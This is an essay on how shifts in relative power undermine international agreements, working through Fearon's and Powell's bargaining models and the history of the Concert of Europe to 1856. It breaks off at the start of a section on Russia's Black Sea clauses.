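# Power shifts and the collapse of international orders, from the Concert of Europe to AI agreements

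## Why a change in relative power can undo an agreement

An international agreement is a bargain between governments, and no authority above them can make them keep it. Each government keeps its side for as long as that suits it better than the alternatives, which have usually included force. The terms therefore tend to reflect the parties' relative strength when they sign. That strength shifts as economies grow at different rates, armies adopt new weapons and alliances change, but the terms stay the same. Scholars of international relations have long studied this mismatch, which led several settlements among the great powers to break down, some of them in war. The subject is current again because governments are discussing agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that may itself change their relative strength.

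The *balance of power* is the distribution of military and economic strength among the main states at a given time. A *power shift* is a change in that distribution large enough to alter what each state could gain by using force or leaving an agreement. Thirty years of slightly faster growth may produce a power shift, but one year does not. The *rising state* is the one whose share of strength grows, and the *declining state* is the one whose share shrinks, even if it is getting richer and better armed in absolute terms. An *international order* is the set of rules, institutions and settled expectations by which the main states deal with one another, and it is wider than any one treaty. Its *founding parties* are the states whose consent created it and whose strength it reflects.

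Two states agree on terms that roughly reflect what each could get by fighting. If one of them grows stronger, it could get more by fighting than the agreement gives it, so it asks for new terms, and the other state will do worse by refusing than by giving way. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. A war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later is a *preventive war*. The rising state would like to avert the attack by promising never to exploit its future strength, but others have little reason to believe the promise, because the rising state will later do better by breaking it. The rising state has a *commitment problem*, meaning that it cannot convince others it will keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it.

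### Why a shift in power does not by itself explain war

War is expensive, so two governments that both see it coming should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. In his example, two players divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

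If one player's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, fighting is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other. Both players then prefer a split to fighting only if the stronger player gets between $60 and $100. An even split, which was well inside the old range, no longer qualifies. An agreement is in the same position after a power shift. But the players could still move to a new split inside the new range.

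A power shift explains why the terms of an agreement come under pressure, but not why the parties fight over them. Fearon found two explanations for fighting that are consistent with rational leaders. The first is that leaders have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at even. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate without revealing how it planned to win. The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken or keeping secrets.

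### Fearon's inequality

Fearon isolated the commitment problem by modeling two states that bargain over time and know everything about each other. A new benefit worth 1 is available in each of infinitely many periods. The rising state names its share, and the declining state either accepts the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit in that period and every later one. The declining state suffers a one-time loss of c if there is a war. Both states value a benefit in the next period at δ times its value now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Receiving the whole benefit in every period is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The rising state would win a war in the first period with probability p₁ and in any later period with a higher probability, p₂.

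It is easiest to start from the second period. If the declining state fights then, it can expect

(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c.

The rising state knows this figure, so it leaves its rival just enough to match it, 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) in each period, and keeps p₂ + c(1 − δ) for itself.

Back in the first period, the declining state weighs an attack against the best peace it could possibly get. An attack is worth

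(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

The best peace gives it the entire benefit for one period, since the rising state cannot hand over more than there is, and after that only the reduced share:

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if the attack is worth more than this peace. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and cancelling whatever appears in both leaves

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

which is the inequality in Fearon's paper. The left side grows with the size of the rise. The right side is what war costs the declining state, scaled down according to how patient the states are. There is one proviso. The later demand, p₂ + c(1 − δ), cannot be more than 1. If war would hurt the declining state so badly that the sum exceeds 1, the rising state will take everything in the later periods without meeting resistance, and the inequality no longer gives the right answer.

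If δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the threshold on the right is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.40 to 0.60 between one period and the next, the left side is 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14, seven times the threshold, so the declining state attacks. An attack is worth 4 to the declining state, while the best available peace is worth only 2.8. To make peace worth as much as an attack, the rising state would have to hand over 2.2 in the first period, but it has only 1 to give.

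War leaves both sides much worse off than a permanent even split, which would be worth 5 to each. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 2, that state can expect only 2 from fighting in the first period. They still fight because both know that the rising state could push its rival's share down to 0.2 from the second period onwards.

The same rise in four steps of 0.05 has a quite different result.

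| Period | Rising state's chance of winning | δ × next chance − present chance (war if above 0.02) | Share the rising state takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.010 | 0.30 |
| 5 and after | 0.60 | no further rise | 0.80 |

The left side never exceeds 0.005, and there is no war. The last column shows why. While the rising state is growing, it takes much less than its strength would allow, which compensates its rival in advance for later losses. If its chance of winning stayed at 0.40, it would take 0.60 in every period. Once it stops growing, it has no reason to hold back, and its share rises to 0.80. The declining state ends up with the same share as it would have after a sudden jump, but it has received enough along the way that fighting would gain it nothing.

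In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears that its rival will one day attack it, as the usual picture of preventive war suggests. The declining state also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall and it would have no reason to attack in the first period.

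Fearon's historical case is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and both Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint there could in principle have suited everyone, but Fearon thought it so obviously unenforceable that nobody would have bothered to propose it. He also cautioned that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war that other causes helped to bring about.

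### How large and how fast

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds that the structure of Fearon's game also appears in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and legislation that parties deliberately make hard to repeal. For example, a temporarily weak government might have to promise rebels many years of concessions to keep them from fighting. But it expects to recover its strength soon, and it will then have no reason to keep its promise. The rebels understand this, so they fight while the government is still weak.

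The general condition, as Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied it to states, needs three quantities. Let B be the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in future. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself at time t by fighting, and M₂(t) what the declining state could secure. Peace must fail at some point if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

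War follows when the rising state's fallback improves by more in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting. This is why large, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones. A shift is rapid if it happens before the parties have had a chance to adjust the terms.

The condition is simpler for states that care almost as much about the future as about the present. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, the declining state fights when the rising state's chance of winning goes up by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 points.

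These figures are more reassuring than Fearon's threshold of 0.02, mostly because of who makes the offers. In Powell's version the declining state makes them, so it keeps the savings from avoiding war even after it has become weaker. Fearon gave that advantage to the rising state. If the declining state makes the offers in the earlier example, with the same jump from 0.40 to 0.60 and the same war cost of 2 on each side, peace is worth 6.4 to it and an attack only 4, so the war does not happen. A declining party that keeps real control over how an agreement changes, such as a veto over amendments, therefore seems able to tolerate a larger loss of strength than one that expects its rival to dictate the changes.

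Powell also considered cases in which states are dividing something that is itself a source of strength, as territory often is. Fearon had shown in an unpublished paper that concessions in such cases do not lead to war as long as small ones bring only small changes in military prospects. Each concession weakens the state that makes it and brings another demand, but that state would rather accept each step than resist. Bargaining can break down when a small concession brings a sudden change in those prospects, as when a border reaches a mountain pass that makes defense or attack far easier for whoever holds it.

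### Whether the result holds up

Whether a gradual shift in power is safe depends on how far ahead the governments concerned are looking. In the worked example, four steps of 0.05 were harmless, but that depended on δ. If δ rises to 0.99, and c rises to 20 so that war still costs the same fraction of what is at stake, the threshold drops to 0.002, while the first small step, from 0.40 to 0.45, scores 0.0455. The same steps now lead to war because a more patient state gives much more weight to the long stretch of worse terms ahead and much less to what it could collect in the meantime. Colin Krainin (2015) made the general point that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. This brings the bargaining models closer to the older power transition theory, which focused on decades of uneven growth.

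A more basic objection is that the rising state should be able to bargain away the shift itself. If its rival fears its future strength, it can give some of that strength up by scrapping a weapons programme, pulling troops back from a border or handing over a fortress. Fearon had noticed this possibility and saw the old diplomatic custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, as a way of doing this. Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) models two states that divide both a territory and a stock of resources that determines who would win a war. In this model, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. If a war breaks out, something must have made negotiating over power impossible or not worthwhile.

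Several of Chadefaux's examples support his argument. The removal of Soviet missiles settled the Cuban crisis of 1962, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of threatening weapons. Some of his other examples are less comforting. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole German border, and within a week the two countries were at war. The peace settlement of 1919 demilitarised the German Rhineland, but German troops returned in 1936.

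The Rhineland points to a limit of the theory. The model assumes that an agreed division of resources stays in place until the next round of bargaining, but a state can often rebuild what it has given up. A promise not to rebuild can be doubted for the same reason as a promise not to exploit strength. Giving up a source of power removes that doubt only if regaining it would be slow, or visible enough for the other side to respond in time.

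Chadefaux himself listed further obstacles. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may be exposed to another, and domestic politics can also get in the way. Fungibility is a problem too, because his basic model assumes that the sources of power have no other use. That is true of cannon, but an industrial region supports both an army and a population. Bargaining can also fail when one state values the future more than the other does. The objection is therefore logically sound, but the commitment problem remains wherever power is hard to transfer.

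In Fearon's and Powell's basic models, power shifts without anyone choosing it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro think the shifts that matter mostly result from decisions. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary of their argument for general readers on Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and German economies were growing fast relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a threat to its security. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build a nuclear weapon would have transformed the relationship because it would have made Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

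If dangerous shifts in power come from decisions to arm, it matters whether rivals can see the arming. A rival that could see an arms programme from its first day could threaten to attack as soon as work began, so starting the programme would only bring war. Debs and Monteiro therefore focus on arming that rivals can see only imperfectly. A state may then be tempted to arm in secret, and its rival may attack on a suspicion that could be wrong. This combines the two causes that Fearon treated separately, and it makes inspection more useful than in his model, where all sides already have full information. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligent AI, where the extreme case would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

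In *The Armed Peace*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) asked how a war caused by a commitment problem can end in peace. Peace makes sense only if the fighting removes the problem. In the standard model it does, because the winner takes everything permanently. But of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory for one side. A declining state that can hope only for a negotiated peace with an undefeated rival gains less from attacking than Fearon's inequality implies.

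Their own model treats war as a series of battles that use up both sides' resources, with a chance to settle before each one. The risk of war comes from the advantage of striking first, which Powell had shown to be equivalent to a very fast power shift. In the model, large, rapid shifts are not enough to cause war. Peace holds if each side can credibly threaten to fight long enough that a surprise attack would not be worthwhile. It fails when both sides would so obviously be eager to settle that nobody believes the threat. Fighting eventually makes the threats believable by reducing what is left to fight over, and the war can then end. For an agreement under strain, this adds a condition missing from the inequality: whether the other parties would really impose serious losses on a violator. Slantchev has analyzed the European settlement of 1815 from the same perspective.

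The historical record does not settle how often shifts in power lead to war. Both Fearon and Chadefaux cite the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor counted only wars, so his claim leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) examines the shifts themselves and finds that they have only sometimes led to war. It attributes the difference to the type of regime, arguing that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever begun one. The claim about democracies predates the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Statistical tests are also difficult because the theory concerns the shifts that leaders expected, while the usual data record only the power that states actually had. *Shifting Power, Commitment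 Problems, and Preventive War* tries to solve this problem. The models are much better at identifying the conditions that make a shift dangerous than at predicting how often shifts will end in war.

### Three ways an order can end

These models were built to explain preventive war, in which a declining state breaks the order while it is still strong enough to do so, often in the name of defending it. Preventive war requires that the state's loss of position be large compared with the cost of war, and that no available concession can make up for it. At least on this reasoning, nuclear weapons make preventive war less likely among states that have them, because they make war very costly.

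Below the threshold, the rising state is likely to repudiate the old terms openly, as Russia did in 1870 with the treaty clauses that barred its navy from the Black Sea, and the other parties decide that the point is not worth a war. Powell's account of the incentive to renege fits this ending as well as it fits war. The state was weak when it made the promise and has since become strong, so it now does better by breaking the promise than by keeping it. A state in this position is a *revisionist state*, one that wants to change the terms of the existing order, though its aims may not have changed since it signed. In the table above, the terms change in every period and nobody fights. An agreement can survive the shift with new terms if it has an accepted procedure for changing them. Otherwise, the rising state has to break the agreement to get the same result.

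Quiet disuse is harder to identify because no party renounces the agreement. The conferences stop, or they continue while governments settle important matters elsewhere, and the rules remain formally in place because nobody gains enough from attacking them in public. The bargaining models don't include this possibility. In Fearon's game, the rising state makes a demand and its rival must accept or fight, so both sides notice every change in the terms. Real agreements also do more than divide a fixed benefit. They save governments from negotiating each question afresh, and a government can keep using an agreement for that convenience years after it has stopped relying on it for anything serious. An order that ends this way has no obvious end date, and it won't appear in a count of wars and renounced treaties.

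## The Concert of Europe, 1815–1856

The Concert of Europe was the arrangement through which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and, from 1818, France managed the continent's affairs together after the fall of Napoleon. For almost forty years none of the five went to war with another. Nobody formally renounced the Concert, and historians have dated its end as early as 1822 and as late as 1914. They also disagree about whether a power shift contributed much to its end.

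### How the settlement worked

The Concert grew out of a series of treaties and had no charter, secretariat or voting rules. At Chaumont in March 1814, the four allies at war with Napoleon promised to make peace with France only as a group and to keep their alliance for at least 20 years. The Congress of Vienna then redrew the map of Europe, and its Final Act of June 1815 combined the separate territorial deals into a single treaty. In November 1815, after Waterloo, the same four allies signed the Quadruple Alliance. It renewed their promise to act together against France and added that the sovereigns or their ministers would meet periodically to discuss their common interests and how best to keep the peace.

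At Aix-la-Chapelle (Aachen) in 1818 the allies ended their military occupation of France and admitted it to their group. They also renewed the old alliance against France and told the French government so in confidence. France could therefore take part in the group's decisions, but it had good reason to expect the allies to unite against it if it tried to overturn the settlement.

Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, finds four rules in these treaties. First, the great powers had a special status and would run the continent's affairs. Second, no state could change the territorial order without the great powers' consent, or at least without consulting them. Third, the powers would meet when disputes arose. Fourth, conservative monarchies had a better claim to protection than revolutionary governments. Britain never accepted the fourth rule as a general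 principle, and it caused trouble within five years.

Other rules developed in practice. Each power had a sphere of influence in which the others generally deferred to it. Britain's included the Low Countries and the Iberian peninsula, and Russia's included parts of eastern Europe. Austria dominated northern Italy and shared the management of the German Confederation, a loose league of German states, with Prussia. France had little influence at first but later gained some in the southern and eastern Mediterranean. The powers also avoided humiliating one another in public. For example, they would not invite a lesser state to a conference if it was the enemy of a great power.

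The terms reflected the parties' strength in 1815 quite closely. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) gives the size of each army in 1816: 800,000 men for Russia, 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria, 132,000 for France and 130,000 for Prussia. Russia's army was less ready to fight than its size implied, and the British figure leaves out the navy, which had no equal. At Vienna, Tsar Alexander I wanted most of Poland. He already had 200,000 men there and challenged the other powers to drive them out, but they gave way. Prussia, which was much weaker, wanted all of Saxony, and in January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to stop it. By then Alexander had what he wanted, and he stopped supporting his Prussian ally. Prussia had to settle for part of Saxony and some land on the Rhine that it had not particularly wanted.

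### The record

Lascurettes lists 26 congresses and conferences, from the Congress of Vienna to the London conference of 1912–1913 on the Balkans. Fifteen had begun by 1856. Congresses brought together heads of state or their foreign ministers, while ambassadors could handle a conference. The list includes failures such as a meeting planned for Vienna in 1839, which fell apart, and the Vienna conference of 1853, which did not prevent the Crimean War. The total is therefore better evidence of how often the powers tried to settle matters jointly than of how often they succeeded.

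No European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859, according to data that Lascurettes takes from the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. The data must leave out the Free City of Kraków, a very small republic that Austria annexed in 1846 with Russian and Prussian agreement. Even so, the period contrasts sharply with the eighteenth century, when three great powers divided all of Poland among themselves. The states that disappeared after 1859 did so through Italian and German unification.

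The historian Paul Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, cites estimates of 1,858,000 battle deaths in European wars between 1715 and 1792 and 635,000 between 1815 and 1914, or about 24,000 a year against 6,400. Europe's population had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the average European's risk of dying in battle fell by a factor of seven or eight. Schroeder warns that such statistics are unreliable, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. His periods also leave out both the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War.

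Belgium is the clearest example of how the powers handled a dangerous change. The Vienna settlement had joined it to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. When the Belgians rebelled in 1830, Russia mobilised troops to help the Dutch king, and Prussia had its own reasons to intervene. France warned that it would resist, so Prussia stayed out and kept the Russians from marching through its territory. France could have tried to annex Belgium, but its government expected that this would mean war with all the other powers. A conference in London made Belgium independent and permanently neutral, which prevented French control about as well as Dutch rule had. When the Dutch refused to leave Antwerp, a French army forced them out, then marched home three days after the Dutch surrender.

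The crisis of 1840 was more serious. France was backing Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, in his revolt against the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers signed a convention against him without inviting France, which mobilised close to half a million men. King Louis-Philippe decided not to fight and replaced his prime minister. The four powers had clearly stretched the rule against humiliating another member, but France was able to rejoin the group a year later, when it signed a new convention on the Turkish Straits.

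### Why the powers held back

Slantchev argues that the borders drawn in 1815 protected the settlement from the commitment problem described in the previous section, which would otherwise lead us to expect it to fail as soon as a state grew strong enough to break it. Britain and Russia, the two strongest powers, had obtained nearly everything they wanted and had no reason to seek changes on the continent. France and Prussia did have reasons, but the negotiators had drawn the borders so that any gain by either would hurt a group of states strong enough to stop it, which gave those states an interest in enforcing the settlement.

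The Concert differed from collective security, in which every member promises to resist any aggressor. Britain told the congress of 1818 in a memorandum that the treaties allowed each state to resent a violation but did not oblige it to do anything. Slantchev thinks this made the powers' threats more believable, because states that make a general promise are tempted to leave the fighting to others, while a state whose own security is at stake will probably act whether or not it has promised to.

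The political scientist Robert Jervis put more weight on the experience of war. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), he argues that concerts form only after a long war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. The victors are used to working together, still fear their old enemy and know how destructive another war would be. He describes their situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner but both do badly if they try to exploit each other. As memories of the war fade and a new generation takes over, cooperation becomes less attractive and the concert decays.

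This can happen without any power shift, as a simple version of the game shows. Suppose a state gets 3 a year while everyone cooperates, 4 in the one year in which it exploits the others, and 0 a year once cooperation has collapsed. Let δ again be the weight it gives to next year relative to this year. Cooperating is the better choice if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. Now suppose that a generation later its leaders fear collapse less and value it at 2 a year. The threshold rises to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.4 would have kept to the arrangement in 1815 but would break it in 1850, with the balance of power unchanged.

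There are some problems with the evidence for Jervis's theory. Slantchev and Schroeder both point out that earlier wars had been about as exhausting, and the Thirty Years' War probably worse, without producing a comparable concert. The victors of 1815 also came close to fighting one another over Saxony before they finally beat Napoleon. Jervis counts only three concerts in modern history, and two of them, after 1919 and 1945, lasted about a year, which leaves only one long case from which to judge how concerts decay.

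Schroeder argues that the international system changed after 1815, and doubts that statesmen were more peaceful or cautious than their predecessors. The treaties guaranteed the existence and status of every great power, whereas in the eighteenth century rivals had routinely tried to partition one another. The powers kept colonial and naval quarrels out of European politics, and smaller states, such as the members of the German Confederation, kept the large ones apart. He later also stressed new norms that statesmen had learned from the Napoleonic Wars. Slantchev finds the evidence for those norms thin and explains the lenient treatment of France more simply, by British and Austrian fear that France would otherwise team up with Russia.

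These accounts imply different ends for the Concert. If Slantchev is right, it should fail when the benefits each state receives no longer match its strength, or when an important enforcer loses interest. If Jervis is right, it should fade with the generation that fought Napoleon. The structures Schroeder describes could survive both kinds of change.

### Three dates for the end

The case for dating the Concert's end to 1822 rests on the quarrel over revolutions. After uprisings in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau and claimed a general right to reverse revolutions that threatened other states, by force if necessary. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, did not object to Austria putting down a revolt in its own sphere, but he refused to make intervention a principle of the alliance. He killed himself in 1822, and his successor, George Canning,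 was pleased by the return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" After 1822, leaders and foreign ministers almost stopped meeting in person.

Henry Kissinger is among those who end the Concert there. But Greek and Belgian independence and the rescue of the Ottoman sultan in 1840 all came later, so the Concert was clearly still working in some form. Jervis takes a middle position, dating the Concert from 1815 to 1854 but its strongest form only from 1815 to 1822.

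Some date the end of the Concert to 1914 because its conferences went on almost until the First World War and settled a number of colonial and Balkan disputes. But the powers had fought the Crimean, Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars in the meantime, and by then governments no longer settled the questions that mattered most to them together.

Lascurettes prefers to date the Concert's decline to the years from 1848 to 1856. Revolutions broke out across Europe in 1848 and drove Prince Metternich, Austria's leading statesman and the last of the Concert's founders, from office. The new leaders had little experience of the Concert and little trust in one another. They also had to pay much more attention to public opinion, and it was hard to justify concessions made to stay on good terms with a foreign regime that the public detested. Each time one power acted without the others, it became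 a little easier for the next to do the same. Lascurettes regards the Crimean War as a symptom of this decline.

If the revolutions of 1848 destroyed the Concert, no power shift is needed to explain its collapse. But Schroeder notes that when the upheavals of 1848–1850 ended, no two great powers had gone to war, no international border had moved and no state had repudiated a treaty. The revolutions could therefore have destroyed the Concert only after a delay, which Schroeder's account of the following years makes plausible. He describes how governments after 1850, including conservative ones, tried to win over their populations with strong armies and an active foreign policy, and took more risks abroad as a result.

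### What the manufacturing figures can settle

If a power shift ended the Concert, it should be visible in economic strength by the time the Concert ended. The usual source is the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who in 1982 published estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing output, in per cent:

| | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| France | 5.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
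| Russia | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| German states (Germany from 1871) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Austria | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The figures have well-known weaknesses. Bairoch reconstructed them from patchy records, and the world total depends on rough guesses about handicraft production in China and India. All five shares rose between 1830 and 1860 partly because Asia's share was falling, so it is safer to compare the European countries with one another. A large population can produce a respectable total while making very little per head, which makes Russia look more industrialized than it was. The table combines Prussia with the other German states, several of which fought against it in 1866. Manufacturing is also an imperfect guide to military power. Austria comes last in the table for 1830, but in 1816 it had a much bigger army than France or Prussia.

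With those cautions, the main change before 1860 was the rise of Britain. Russian output fell from 59 per cent of the British figure in 1830 to 35 per cent in 1860. German output slipped from 67 to 62 per cent of French output over the same period, then jumped to 109 per cent in 1880.

The table doesn't help with 1822, but scholars who date the Concert's end to that year blame the quarrel over revolutions, not a change in relative strength. For 1848–1856, the evidence that a power shift ended the Concert is mixed. Britain had gained the most power, but it had no territorial ambitions on the continent and so no reason to demand new terms there. The rise of Germany, which later did most to upset the balance, had hardly begun. But Russia, whose army had held much of the system together, was falling well behind the richest of its potential enemies. If the Concert lasted until 1914, it survived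 decades of Germany's rise.

The 1850s look more like a case of a declining state overestimating its position. They do not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a rising state outgrows the terms and breaks them.

### The Crimean War

The Crimean War began with a dispute between France and Russia over the rights of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Russia had long claimed to protect the empire's Orthodox Christians, and Napoleon III of France took up the Catholic side. In July 1853 Tsar Nicholas I sent troops into the Danubian Principalities, which are now part of Romania but were then under Ottoman rule. Diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise, but the sultan would not accept it without changes. By the spring of 1854 Britain and France were fighting Russia on the Ottoman side. They landed in the Crimea that September and took the naval base of Sevastopol a year later.

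According to Slantchev, Napoleon III wanted this confrontation. France could not challenge the settlement in western Europe because Britain and Russia would unite against it, as the Belgian affair had shown. The Ottoman lands lay outside the Vienna treaties, and British and Russian interests clashed there, so a quarrel in the east could split the two powers. In Lascurettes's account, an obscure disagreement got out of hand, and Nicholas's rashness did the most to cause the war. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a French plan would still have needed Russian mistakes to work.

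Nicholas misjudged the other powers, and Slantchev suggests several reasons for his confidence. Russia had fought the Ottomans in 1828 without interference from the others. France had backed down in the last eastern crisis. In 1849 Russian troops had saved the Austrian emperor from a Hungarian revolution, so Nicholas could expect Austria to repay the favour. Instead, France fought, Britain joined it, and Austria forced the Russians out of the Principalities without entering the war. This looks more like the first of Fearon's two explanations for war, in which leaders misjudge their opponents, than like a preventive war.

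The fighting showed how much weaker Russia had become. An army that had seemed able to intimidate the continent could not hold a fortress on its own soil. The war strained the economy so much that Alexander II, who succeeded Nicholas in March 1855, had to worry about the regime's survival. He made peace and turned to reforms that would take nearly two decades to produce results. Schroeder, however, thinks the common picture of a mighty Russia exposed as weak in the Crimea is greatly exaggerated, because Russia had never dominated Europe after 1815. If he is right, the war changed other governments' beliefs about Russian strength more than it changed the strength itself. That distinction may not have mattered much for the Concert, since deterrence had depended on those beliefs.

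In other ways the Crimean War was contained. Lord Palmerston, prime minister of Britain from 1855, wanted to take large territories from Russia. Britain and France spent two years trying to draw in Austria, Prussia and the German Confederation, but the only neutral that joined them was the small kingdom of Sardinia-Piedmont. In the end France, with Austrian help, persuaded Britain to make peace sooner than it wanted, and borders hardly changed.

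In an earlier book, which Lascurettes quotes, Schroeder stated the Concert's first law as "Thou shalt not challenge or seek to humiliate another great power" and accused Britain and France of breaking it in their treatment of Russia. The peace of 1856 barred the Russian navy from the Black Sea. Russia had until recently been the chief defender of the 1815 settlement, but from then on it was a revisionist state.

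Slantchev's best evidence for the importance of this change is a pair of crises over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies ruled by the Danish king. Both began when Denmark tried to bind Schleswig more closely to itself, and in both Prussia took up the German cause. In 1848 Russia, supported by Britain and France, warned Prussia off, and Prussia accepted an armistice. In 1864 Russia made no such threat, and Prussia and Austria took the duchies by force. Austria's involvement makes the comparison less clean than he suggests, because Denmark's rescuers would have faced a stronger opponent the second time. But a hostile Russian army at Prussia's back would very likely still have made a difference.

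In Slantchev's account, a power shift was part of the reason the Concert ended. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War revealed that it was weaker than others had thought, and the peace terms took away its reason to support the system. Russia's loss of interest did at least as much damage as its loss of strength, because a weaker Russia that still valued the settlement could have threatened Prussia in 1864. Slantchev also doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer even without the war, and here he is describing an ordinary power shift.

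### Italy and Germany

The real redistribution of power in Europe followed within fifteen years. In 1859 France and Sardinia-Piedmont went to war with Austria, and by 1861 most of Italy was a single kingdom. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–1871, and became the core of a German Empire stronger than either. The powers had not jointly agreed to any of this in advance. Yet none of these wars became a general European war, and nobody organised a coalition afterwards to reverse the results.

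Schroeder thinks that what remained of the Concert made wars harder to start and easier to stop than they had been for ambitious rulers in the eighteenth century. In April 1859, European mediation came so close to preventing the war that Count Cavour, the prime minister of Sardinia-Piedmont, wanted that he was about to resign when Austria rescued him by sending an ultimatum. Otto von Bismarck became head of the Prussian government in 1862 and needed four years to manoeuvre Austria into war under the right conditions.

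The acceptance of the outcome is more surprising. In the previous century, Austria had refused for decades to accept the loss of one province, Silesia, to Prussia. Now it had lost its leading position in Germany and Italy, yet it sought good relations with Italy and an alliance with Germany. Russia had always relied on a divided Germany as a shield to its west, but gave that up without a fight. Even France, which never accepted the loss of Alsace-Lorraine, accepted the union of southern Germany with Prussia, although Schroeder thinks the union was far more dangerous to France.

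In the bargaining models, a large and rapid shift in power is dangerous, so the lack of a wider war needs explaining. One reason is that the fighting was over, and the states with most to lose had been beaten, before anyone could be sure how much had changed. The undefeated states had other priorities. Russia resented the peace of 1856 more than it feared Prussia, and Britain had largely withdrawn from continental affairs. This was hardly a success for the Concert. Schroeder thinks the powers' acceptance of the two unifications was in many ways a fatal error, and that they should at least have controlled and legalised them together, even after the fact.

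### What loose procedure could absorb

Lascurettes argues that the Concert often survived because its rules were loose. The powers had agreed on how to deal with problems but not on what the answers should be. If Prussia had held a formal veto in 1815, he argues, its demand for Saxony might have wrecked the Congress of Vienna. A veto would also have deadlocked the Concert over revolutions in 1820. Instead, the other powers pressed Prussia until it gave way, and they left the dispute over revolutions unresolved while they continued with other business. The loose rules also let states miss meetings without leaving the Concert, and let France return in 1841, a year after the others had expelled it.

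The Concert could also accommodate new borders, and even new states, as long as the major powers tolerated them. But it could not make any state act. The British memorandum of 1818 had left enforcement to whichever states felt injured, and this worked while Russia and Britain felt injured by the same things. Once they no longer did, neither Denmark in 1864 nor Austria in 1866 could invoke an obligation on other states to act.

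The scholars disagree most sharply about the decision to leave the Ottoman Empire and the colonies out of the settlement. Schroeder considers it one of the Concert's great strengths because it kept quarrels overseas from spreading to Europe, as they had throughout the eighteenth century. Slantchev sees a flaw that would eventually turn two of the system's main powers against each other. Both have a case, since the separation held for decades but depended on Britain and Russia not caring enough about the Ottoman Empire to fight over it.

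The powers also had no procedure for revising the bargain as the value of its parts changed. The Rhineland, which Prussia had reluctantly accepted in 1815, held the coal on which Prussia later built its industry. Nobody at Vienna had foreseen this, and no later conference considered how it had changed the balance of power.

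## Russia and the Black Sea clauses, 1856–1871

The peace treaty that ended the Crimean War barred the Russian navy from the Black Sea in perpetuity. Russia repudiated the ban fourteen years and seven months later, on 31 October 1870, four days after Prussia captured the French army besieged at Metz. By the following March, the other signatories had agreed to a new treaty that omitted the ban.

### The terms

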